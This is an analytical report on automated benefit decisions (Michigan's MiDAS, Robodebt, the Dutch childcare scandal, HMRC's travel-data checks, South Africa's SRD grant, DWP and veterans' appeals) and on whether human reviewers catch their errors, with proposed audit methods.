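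The studies did not vary these conditions one at a time, so none of the conditions is a proven cause. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this and say that experience may explain their result. Many of the Allegheny workers had learnt to read the county's records before the score existed. Staff who have always had a score may not learn to read records as well, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in a report with the same score. This shows that experience changes decisions, but not that senior workers are better at choosing which families to investigate.

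## Inquiries into benefit systems that failed

The field studies could seldom establish which decisions were wrong. After a scandal, an agency or auditor may recheck tens of thousands of files and count the decisions it would now reverse. Such counts exist for benefit systems in Michigan and the UK, while courts and official inquiries have examined others in Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa. In some of these systems, no official looked at the case before the claimant lost money, so the failure can't show how well reviewers perform. Michigan's count is the most useful because the state published separate figures for fraud findings made by the computer alone and those passed to an investigator.

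### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. It ran without human backup until August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

Much of the trouble came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but unemployment benefit depends on weekly earnings, so the agency spread the quarterly figure evenly over the weeks. Suppose the warehouse worker earned $3,900 in the first five weeks of a quarter and claimed benefit for the other eight. Averaging would give her $300 of wages in every week, including the eight for which she had truthfully reported none, and her claim would look fraudulent.

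The state finished re-examining these cases in August 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two groups and excludes people who had appealed.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
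| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Martin and colleagues cite Michigan as an example of software deciding without human review, which happened in about two thirds of the state's fraud findings. Reversals total about 44,000, more than twice the 20,000 false accusations the agency first acknowledged. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the familiar 93 per cent error rate, which comes from an early review of only some of the cases. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that a $20 million settlement reached them almost nine years later.

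Fraud findings were false in 85 per cent of the cases the computer settled alone and 44 per cent of those referred to investigators, but the published figures do not show how much of this difference was due to the investigators. Nothing suggests that the agency chose at random which cases to refer, and the figures leave out everyone whom an investigator cleared. They are consistent with investigators having caught 86 per cent of the false flags they received, or none. The first would be true if 85 per cent of the referred flags were false and investigators never cleared a real fraudster. To end up with about 12,650 sound findings and 9,940 false ones, they would then have received some 84,000 flags and cleared about 62,000 people. The second would be true if 44 per cent of the referred flags were false from the start and investigators confirmed every flag.

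Even on the generous assumption, investigators approved nearly 10,000 findings that the state later withdrew. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learnt something new, and in 7.5 per cent it already had information that had arrived after the original decision. Most of these mistakes came from a method that was the agency's as much as the software's, so an investigator who checked the division would have found it correct.

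A reversal does not prove that the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. The agency says that most people whose findings it reversed, across both groups, had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The computer had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud, with no evidence of intent.

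Appeals did little to correct this. The agency counts 4,955 cases resolved through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total. It eventually reversed 70 per cent of the findings in cases where people never appealed.

Two outside professors sent the Department of Labor a report of their concerns, including that MiDAS produced far more fraud findings per case than staff once had, according to Michigan Public (2015). A congressman later called for a full review. Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings, but in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer describes daily calls about problems like the old ones. This is one lawyer's impression and does not include an error rate.

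### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with income averaging on a much larger scale. Its welfare agency compared tax office records of annual earnings with the fortnightly earnings that recipients had reported. If the two did not match, it asked the recipient to explain. When people did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefit for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

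Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payroll records. Robodebt, as the press named it, largely removed that step and left recipients to disprove the debt. This change also made the scheme cheap enough to run at such volume. Most of these debts had no reviewer whose performance anyone could assess.

Australian government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging, the method later used in the Robodebt scheme, might not be lawful. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

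Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, identified the error early, ruling in several cases in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. He had an ordinary case file, but also the legal training and authority to ask whether the calculation was a lawful basis for the decision. The department neither appealed against his rulings nor changed its practice, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so correcting one person's debt did not help others whose debts had been calculated the same way.

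### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and it sent those with the highest scores to an official to check manually before deciding them. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the official received no information about why the model had scored an application as high risk.

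Unlike the DWP employees who check advances, the Dutch official knew that the model had marked an application as suspect, but not why. That gives a reviewer grounds for suspicion but nothing specific to test. In signal detection terms, this would likely change the reviewer's criterion without improving sensitivity.

Even a well-informed official might have done great harm, because the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who lacked a document or had paid slightly too little of her own contribution could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands or tens of thousands of euros. A reviewer who correctly found a small mistake was expected to impose this debt even if it was ruinous. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

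Many of the families' cases did not involve the model. In some fraud investigations, the authority stopped payments to every parent who used a particular childminding agency before examining them individually. Early official estimates put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents, and the government later raised that figure. Because the total includes cases that did not involve the model, it cannot be used to calculate what share of the model's wrong flags officials caught.

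The parents' lawyer, the National Ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament exposed the affair. In 2020 the data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The same year, a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, for which it also blamed the legislature and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

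### HMRC and the families who seemed to have emigrated

To find parents who had moved abroad but kept claiming child benefit, the UK's HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline records and identify those who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025, immediately suspending each family's payments and asking for proof that they lived in the UK. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had decided to suspend the payments.

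HMRC knew that travel records could not prove where someone lived. The data included trips that people had booked but not taken. They also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had therefore checked each claimant against the department's own payroll tax records (PAYE) and dropped the case if the person was evidently still working in Britain.

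Those staff were not available in time for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. Staff made this change at a workshop without formally assessing the risk. The Home Office matching also now covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that one father whose payments stopped had taken his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying in and out of Heathrow. The pilot's 12-month window would have excluded that trip. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that another family had abandoned its journey because a child had a seizure at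 the departure gate.

PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) gave the figure that most of the press repeated, 17,000, but HMRC has since lowered it. In a September 2026 letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote that about 14,400 of 23,800 families were eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, were not. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had corrected its earlier data after further quality assurance.

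Both of the newer numbers are uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have restored payments to some who had left the country. It also ended payments to people who never answered. In January, 5,600 of the open cases concerned people who had not responded and whom HMRC deemed to have left. The number it classed as ineligible rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 two months later, then fell by 300 as some families successfully challenged the decision. These statistics would not distinguish a family that had emigrated from one that had moved house and missed the letters.

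The lack of a payroll check caused a good part of the harm. Once the problem was public, HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simplified version, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments, 22 per cent of the total. This suggests that the staff could have done the check, though HMRC says the simplified version was less robust and favoured the claimant. Even if they had used it before suspending anyone, about 18,500 families would still have lost their payments, and nearly half of those have turned out to be eligible.

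In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 flagged claimants (90 per cent) were eligible. Many people there fly out of the UK but return through Ireland and across the land border, where no airline records them. An official who knew this could have doubted the flag without checking another database.

HMRC counted ineligible claims and money saved, but it did not directly measure what was happening to eligible families. Complaints about child benefit overall did not rise, but telephone calls rose from 132 in one week of mid-September to 2,156 in one week of mid-October, around when journalists and MPs took up the issue. Since March 2026 families have had a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and staff do the payroll check first. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 cases closed under the new process were ineligible. That share may rise, because in the first rollout HMRC tended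 to clear eligible families sooner than it confirmed ineligible ones.

### South Africa's automated grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, goes to working-age adults with almost no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against government databases, including those for unemployment insurance, tax and student aid, and, since 2022, against their bank accounts. No official examines the case first. The state's counsel argued that human intervention for some 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

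The databases were badly out of date. In the first weeks of the grant in 2020, 2.1 million of the 3.3 million rejected applicants were turned down because their names were on the unemployment insurance database. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that SASSA later said up to 85 per cent of those rejections may have been wrong. That would be up to about 1.8 million people. The High Court judgment by Twala (2025) records, among the applicants' arguments, a 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The estimate is based on the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs, not on a review of individual files.

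The bank check showed how much money had arrived in an account but not why. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that a temporary loan, or money received on someone else's behalf, could count as income. Under the April 2022 rules, the bank result prevailed if it conflicted with the databases.

The judgment's figures suggest that people lost out by not reapplying as well as through automated rejection. When those rules took effect, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, but applications also fell, from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million. The approval rate was about 69 per cent both before and after. Everyone had to apply again, and only online, under a lower income limit. The people who dropped out at this stage had no rejection for a reviewer to correct.

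Internal appeals went to an independent tribunal, but the regulations barred applicants from submitting any evidence that they had not given SASSA when they applied. allAfrica reports that the High Court found that the appeals process repeated the same problems. This does not establish that the tribunal reran the database checks. Even if it did not, a person whom an old record showed as employed could not submit a new letter proving that the job had ended. The state conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow, but its counsel told the appeal court that people wrongly excluded because of outdated records could appeal and have their information corrected.

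In January 2025 the High Court held several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks and the online-only application. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) notes that the court also required the government to let people submit new evidence on appeal. The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

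The parties disagree about whether the wrongful rejections were mistakes. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, the judge held that the government could not design its checks with the ulterior motive of limiting how many people received the grant. The National Treasury denies this motive and says that the bank check is the most reliable test of need available. But the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were eligible and, according to the applicants, had budgeted for 8 million, so officials who corrected every wrongful rejection would have exhausted the budget.

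### Which errors a reviewer could have found

The cases offer less support than one might expect for the most obvious explanation, that reviewers failed because they saw only the data the software had used.

| System | Main kinds of error | Official before the harm | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, computer alone | Rule; missing circumstance (intent) | None | Weekly wages; the claimant's account |
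| MiDAS, referred cases | Mostly rule | Investigator | Weekly wages; a legal challenge to averaging |
| Robodebt | Rule | None for most debts | Payslips; a legal challenge to averaging |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Prediction; rule | Official, not told why the case was flagged | The reason for the flag; a legal challenge to full repayment |
| HMRC | Data; missing circumstance | Mostly temporary staff | Payroll records; a call to the family |
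| South African grant | Data; rule; missing circumstance | None | Current employment records; the reason for a deposit |

The explanation that reviewers were misled cannot apply to Robodebt, the South African grant or most of MiDAS, because they had no reviewer. Those cases show how the software failed without supervision. We can conclude that a reviewer would have prevented the failures only if we assume the reviewer was good at the job.

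It only partly fits HMRC. Staff acted on little more than the travel match, but the contrary evidence was in their own department's records, and managers had postponed looking at it. The Dutch officials could ask parents for documents that were not part of the model's input. In Michigan, investigators could in principle have obtained weekly wages from employers, but the later review found that this was often difficult. About a fifth of the reversals that the agency explained were based on information missing from the original decision, so better files would have helped some people there.

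The more common obstacle was that officials had to follow the same rule as the software. Michigan's averaging and the Dutch demand for full repayment were both agency policy. A caseworker who refused to apply them would have been overruling superiors, and more data would not have given them the authority to do that. Carney, a tribunal member, had that authority and found the fault in Robodebt from individual cases. He is only one example, but his case suggests that correcting errors in a rule requires someone who can question the rule and whose decision binds the agency in other cases.

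None of the worst damage required sophisticated software. A clerk with a calculator can average wages, and the HMRC match compared lists. Only the Dutch model's main fault lay partly in prediction, and the repayment policy there probably did more harm than the scores. Research on whether people can detect a bad risk score is therefore of limited help with failures like these, because the official would have had to notice that the question itself was wrong.

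### The cases nobody investigates

Case reports are a biased sample because they mostly cover systems that failed. When an official spots a misread payslip and corrects it, Parliament does not order an inquiry and no newspaper reports it. Suppose that 100 agencies give reviewers enough time and authority, and another 100 ask reviewers only for a signature. If two agencies in the first group and ten in the second fail badly, real review has cut the number of disasters by four fifths. But someone who reads only the 12 resulting inquiries, which leave out the other 188 agencies, could conclude that review is useless, because a human reviewer was present every time and did not prevent the disaster.

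Because of the same bias, this list overstates how often outsiders find the error. In all five cases, claimants, lawyers, journalists or politicians forced the agencies to act, and the agencies' own statistics did not prompt them to. An agency that finds such a fault in its first month fixes it quietly, so its success would not appear on this list.

Inquiries also look mainly at harm to claimants. All five systems refused, suspended or recovered payments too readily. When software wrongly approves payments, no group of injured families demands a review, and the officials who miss those errors rarely have to explain themselves to a commission. Hindsight is another source of bias, because the decisive document is easier to recognise once an investigator knows how the case ended.

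HMRC's pilot shows how much can go wrong without attracting notice. In 2024 the department suspended payments to 3,656 families and later confirmed that 1,411 of them (39 per cent) were eligible, even though the pilot used experienced staff and included the payroll check. HMRC judged that the pilot had exceeded its objectives, a cross-government board recommended wider use, and the auditors examined it only after the larger rollout had failed.

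## What agencies' own figures on review show

Agencies routinely count what their reviewers do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Their figures could therefore balance the evidence from inquiries, which comes mostly from failures. But agencies usually publish figures for overrides, errors found or money saved, none of which measures how many errors the reviewers missed.

### Override rates and review times

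Three European systems often come up in arguments about how rarely officials override software. Poland's employment offices used a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help, until the government abandoned the scheme in 2019. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and Spanish police have used VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The rarity of overrides could mean that officials approve whatever the software produces, as critics believe, or equally that the software is usually right.

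To find out which, an agency has to check the outputs that officials left unchanged. Suppose officials change 100 of 10,000 outputs, and all 100 changes are correct. The agency draws 500 of the 9,900 unchanged outputs at random and asks other officials to decide those cases without seeing the output or the first decision. This is called a blind re-decision. If 2 of the 500 are wrong, about 40 errors remain among the unchanged outputs, and the original officials caught roughly 70 per cent of all errors. If 50 are wrong, about 990 errors remain, and the original officials caught about 9 per cent. A sample of 500 gives only a rough estimate, but it can distinguish these two results, even though the override rate is 1 per cent in both.

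Review times are more informative in one respect, because a very short time can rule out a full reading of the file. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals of decisions on their benefits, mostly for disability. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the researchers whose study of the Board appears below, reports that a judge there must decide 25 to 30 cases a week and that a typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 80 to 96 minutes per case. Reading a 2,000-page file in that time would take more than 20 pages a minute, so judges must depend heavily on the attorneys who draft their decisions, much as an official depends on a summary written by software.

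Review times are hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers checked, and a short review is easier to defend if the reviewer is looking for one kind of mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes per case to check food-benefit decisions for income errors alone. Broader checks took about seven and a half minutes.

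Canada's public documents on its visa software describe safeguards more than results. Since 2018 the immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to condense visa files into simplified views so that officers can decide much faster. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports lawyers' complaints that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and refused people in stock phrases that seemed unconnected to their evidence. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. This may settle whether rules on automated decisions apply, but an officer can just as easily miss a document left out of the condensed view whether or not AI produced it.

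A separate Canadian system sorts visitor visa applications by risk. The department has published the impact assessment it had to complete before using the system, along with a peer review by the National Research Council. The assessment is a questionnaire with many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system affects access to rights or services and whether it includes human oversight. The weighted answers produce an impact level from one to four, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. Because departments complete the assessment before a system is in use, it cannot show how often officers later disagree with the software, or whether they are right to. The UK Home Office used a comparable tool to sort visa applications until 2020, when it withdrew the tool after campaigners brought a legal challenge.

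### The claims that a model passes over

A model that chooses which cases are reviewed would limit even perfect reviewers. DWP is testing such a model in 2026 to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Review programme. According to IBTimes UK, DWP's most senior official, Sarah Healey, says that the model helps staff prioritise cases and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP keeps some selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system from abuse.

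The Administrative Fairness Lab's figure, that 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, matches the programme's results before the test. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that agents completed 1,149,940 reviews by the end of March 2025 and found 243,600 claims to be incorrect, including some that were underpaid. In December 2024 a minister told MPs that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select the cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). The 21 per cent is therefore a possible baseline for the model, not a measure of its performance.

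It is an awkward baseline, because the share of reviews that found an error fell every year.

| Financial year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |

DWP may have started with the most doubtful claims and moved on to ordinary ones as the programme grew. The many new agents, some of whom work for an outside contractor, may have been worse at finding errors, or claims may have become more accurate. If 25 per cent of the claims the model selects turn out to be wrong, DWP could attribute the improvement to the model only if the same staff had also reviewed claims chosen by the old method, or at random, over the same period.

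A high error rate among the selected claims would not show how many errors the model missed. Suppose 100,000 of a million claims contain an error. The model selects 100,000 claims for review, of which 30,000 contain an error. The model looks effective because the claims it selects are three times as likely to contain an error as claims in general. But even if reviewers correct all 30,000, the other 70,000 errors are among the 900,000 claims that no one reviews, so review corrects only 30 per cent of all errors.

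The gap may also persist if the department later retrains the model on the results of those reviews, because the new version would have few examples of the errors the old one missed. A department can avoid this by reserving some reviews for claims picked at random, regardless of score.

The older advances model shows how uncertain estimates can be without a large random sample. According to Trendall, DWP told MPs that over three years its staff had rejected about 7,000 advance requests that the model had marked as high risk, which directly saved less than £5 million, or under £1.7 million a year on average. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances and estimated that fraud and error in them came to between nothing and £60 million. The model and its reviewers stopped almost all the fraud that reached them if the true figure was close to nothing, but less than 3 per cent if it was £60 million.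 DWP says that its other controls prevented much more. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of DWP's letter to MPs, the department has no formal programme of random enquiries that would measure advances fraud precisely, apart from the control cases among the flagged requests.

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, an MP, asked for some of the missing figures: how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament published the answer, which gave none of these. After its denial about fraud referrals, DWP described its plan to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31. In one section of a data protection assessment, DWP redacted everything except the words "There will always be a human intervention", which a thread on rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers, uses as its title.

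Savings are a poor substitute for error rates because they depend on assumptions about the future. When an agent corrects an overpayment, DWP estimates how long it would otherwise have continued. Targeted Case Review saved £1,168 million in its first three years if DWP counts all the prevented payments when the agent finds the error, or £581 million if it counts each payment when it would have been due. Both totals leave out the burden on people whose claims were correct, who made up nearly four in five of those reviewed. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) begins to document that burden through interviews with 22 claimants.

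### A quality programme that did not improve decisions

Agencies were measuring the quality of their staff's decisions long before they used prediction models. In 1998, the Board of Veterans' Appeals began having experienced lawyers review a random sample of its decisions. Because the sample was random, researchers could later test whether this kind of review led to better decisions.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board sent a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

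The review made no appreciable difference. Veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at about the same rate, and the court sent both kinds back about equally often. The large number of cases made the estimates precise enough that a sizeable benefit is unlikely.

Meanwhile, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR reports two reasons to doubt this. The court found inadequate reasoning six times as often as the quality team did in the same decisions. The court also reversed or sent back three quarters of the decisions that veterans appealed after the team had passed them as error-free.

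The second comparison could understate accuracy because veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal. If the team passed 1,000 decisions, veterans appealed 80 and the court rejected 60, three quarters of the appealed decisions would have failed, but nobody would have tested the other 920. The true accuracy rate could be much higher than one in four. The comparison of reviewed with unreviewed drafts avoids this problem because the drafts the attorneys saw were selected at random.

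The figures also suggest why the programme achieved so little. An accuracy rate of 94 per cent means that the attorneys found an error in only 6 of every 100 drafts they reviewed. Even if judges corrected all six, the review would leave the other 94 largely unchanged. To prevent many more rejections by the court, the attorneys would have had to apply a standard closer to the court's, but that would have lowered the published accuracy rate.

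Ho and colleagues see this conflict as the explanation. The office that was supposed to find errors also produced the figure Congress used to judge the Board, so every error it found made the Board look worse. They conclude from internal records that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office. He says in Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) that the Board was using some of its most talented attorneys to produce "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

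*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a later report by GAO, Congress's audit office, supports this account. It describes how the Board counted errors at the time. Reviewing attorneys looked only for mistakes that the Board considered "undebatable", and they could tell the judge about an error only if a majority of them and their chief agreed on it. The judge could ignore the advice, and the Board did not track whether anyone had corrected the draft.

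The Board's accuracy target for 2022 was 92 per cent. Its attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. One official calculated the figures and nobody checked them. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. Meanwhile, the court was sending back all or part of more than 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed.

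Board officials told GAO that about three quarters of the reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations, that the standard for an adequate explanation is subjective, and that the parties often settled these cases without a judge examining them. The court rarely reversed the outcome itself. Some of the decisions may therefore have been right but badly explained. Still, an inadequate explanation is a legal error, and the veteran has to wait for a new decision. The officials also said that reducing the number of cases sent back was not their goal, although it had been one of the original programme's two stated aims.

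The Board's accuracy rate had long depended on what it counted as an error. GAO (2002) found that the Board was including mistakes of format that would never lead the court to reject a decision, and calculated that the 2001 rate would have been 92 per cent without them. *VA Disability Benefits* (GAO, 2005) reported that the department had taken steps to correct the calculation. The criticism was sensible, since such mistakes do veterans little harm. But removing them would have raised the published rate without changing any decisions, so readers comparing years could easily mistake the new definition for an improvement.

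### Food benefits and the price of a reported error

Quality control in SNAP is more thorough than the Board's. Each month state administrators draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information to determine whether each household was eligible and how much it should have received. The new information can reveal an undisclosed job that neither the caseworker nor any software could have detected from the file.

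The federal government uses these results to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is the money overpaid plus the money underpaid, as a percentage of all benefits issued. A state that overpays one household by $100 and underpays another by the same amount has therefore made $200 of errors. In the 2024 financial year, the auditors counted an error only if the payment was wrong by more than $56.

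The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits themselves, but under the budget law Congress passed in 2025, states will have to pay part of that cost from October 2027 if their reported error rate is 6 per cent or more. According to Chohlas-Wood, their share starts at 5 per cent of benefit spending and rises with the error rate, which could cost some states more than a billion dollars a year. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits would pay nothing at an error rate of 5.9 per cent and $100 million at 6 per cent.

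A sample cannot measure the rate that precisely. If 6 per cent of all cases were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would usually give a figure between about 4.5 and 7.5 per cent. The official rate is based on dollars rather than cases, so its margin is different, but two equally accurate states could still fall on opposite sides of the threshold by chance.

States can respond by making fewer mistakes. They are training staff, rewriting instructions for applicants and replacing old computer systems. Some have an experienced reviewer check a case before the first payment, and one state projected that checking for the most likely errors in this way would cut its error rate by about a quarter. Any mistake these reviewers correct helps the household and improves the state's figures.

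A state can also lower its reported rate without improving any payment. Even the smaller federal penalties for high error rates that existed before the new law gave states an incentive to do this. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that some states gave extra scrutiny to cases their own auditors had marked as errors, looking for ways to reduce the error or remove the case from the sample. Several states later paid to settle federal claims that they had submitted false figures, and the department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016.

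This kind of second look biases the error rate even if every correction is honest. Suppose the auditors first find errors worth 7 per cent of benefits, and closer inspection shows that a fifth of that amount was not in error. Removing it lowers the state's rate to 5.6 per cent, below the threshold. But the auditors will also have missed errors in the cases they marked as correct. If those are worth another 1.4 per cent of benefits, the true rate is still 7 per cent, as the state would have found if it had checked both groups equally closely.

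In both programmes, the organisation being judged produced the measure and stood to gain from a good result. The Board protected its reputation by defining errors narrowly, and some states avoided penalties by looking harder at one kind of case. An override rate would be even easier to manipulate. If a regulator set a minimum of 5 per cent, an agency could meet it by telling each official to change one output in 20.

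SNAP has a safeguard that the Board's programme lacked. Federal reviewers re-examine a random selection of the cases in each state's sample, and the government uses the disagreements to adjust the state's reported rate. If the state found errors worth 5.6 per cent in those cases and the federal reviewers found 7 per cent, the official rate would rise. States therefore gain much less from lenient auditing. The court that hears veterans' appeals is independent of the Board, but it sees only the cases that veterans bring, so its decisions cannot be used to correct the Board's accuracy rate in the same way.

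Federal re-review did not prevent the distortions the inspector general found. Federal reviewers start from the state's file, so they may not notice if the state left out unfavourable evidence or wrongly dropped a difficult case as incomplete. Their position is also less neutral than it was, because a higher error rate will now shift costs from the federal budget to the state's.

Even an accurate payment error rate also leaves out people whom the state wrongly turns away, because the sample includes only households that receive benefits. States check refusals separately, but the new charges depend only on payment errors. This adds to the existing pressure to question doubtful payments more than doubtful refusals. Chohlas-Wood notes that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the charges.

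## Audits and monitoring that would measure whether review corrects errors

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by deciding a sample of real cases again, or by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers notice. Both methods take staff time, and either one gives a wrong number that looks exact if it is used carelessly.

### Deciding real cases a second time

A blind re-decision audit begins once the decisions are final. Someone outside the office draws a random sample from all the cases the software processed, including those it approved without human review. An audit that omits those cases can still measure how reviewers perform, but not how many errors the agency as a whole fails to catch. A clerk removes any notes that would reveal the software's output or the first decision, and a second official then decides each case. The auditors compare this new decision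 with the software's output and the first decision.

The second official also makes mistakes. Suppose reviewers approved 1,000 outputs, 10 of which were wrong, and the second official errs in 5 per cent of cases. The two will disagree on about 59 outputs, and the second official will be wrong on roughly 50 of those. An auditor who counted every disagreement as a missed error would overstate the number of missed errors about sixfold. A panel of experienced staff should therefore settle the disagreements without knowing who made which decision.

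Even a good panel will split over questions such as whether the warehouse worker had "good cause" to resign. Magesh and colleagues cite research on "benefits roulette", in which the result may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Disagreement among experts is a fair objection to any single error rate, so if the panel agrees that 60 decisions were wrong and splits over another 25, the agency should publish both figures. Publishing only the 60 would make the agency look more accurate than it may be, as when the Board of Veterans' Appeals counted only "undebatable" errors. The 25 also show where claimants depend on luck and the agency needs a clearer rule.

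Reviewers can also agree on a wrong decision. If Michigan's agency had asked a second investigator to re-decide its fraud cases, that person would probably have averaged the same quarterly wages and confirmed the same false findings. The panel therefore needs a member who did not learn the rules from the agency, such as a tribunal judge or a welfare lawyer, and it should examine some cases on which everyone agreed. The auditors should also telephone the claimants in a smaller group of cases, because rereading a file cannot reveal facts missing from it.

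Magesh and colleagues note that federal and state quality assurance teams already check a random sample of American unemployment eligibility decisions each quarter. These teams have to see each decision because they judge the adjudicator's reasoning. But for part of the sample, they could first decide the case themselves without seeing the adjudicator's decision, then read the adjudicator's reasons.

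### How many cases an audit needs

The precision of a catch rate depends on how many wrong outputs the audit contains, however many cases the auditors read. If reviewers catch a share *c* of *n* wrong outputs, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*).

If a reviewer catches 40 per cent of wrong outputs, an estimate of that rate based on 200 wrong outputs has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Auditors can plant 200 errors in a test, but in real work with an error rate of 5 per cent, they have to re-decide about 4,000 cases to find that many. If they re-decide only 400, they will find about 20 wrong outputs. The margin then grows to about 21 points, so the same reviewer could easily appear to catch 20 or 60 per cent.

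Even a margin of error of 7 percentage points may be too wide. Reviewer A, from the earlier example, has to catch more than 38 per cent of wrong outputs to correct more errors than they introduce. If an audit measured a rate of 40 per cent, with a range from 33 to 47, it would not establish whether Reviewer A meets that threshold. Halving the margin requires four times as many wrong outputs in the sample. An agency would need about 385 wrong outputs before training and another 385 afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 40 to 50 per cent.

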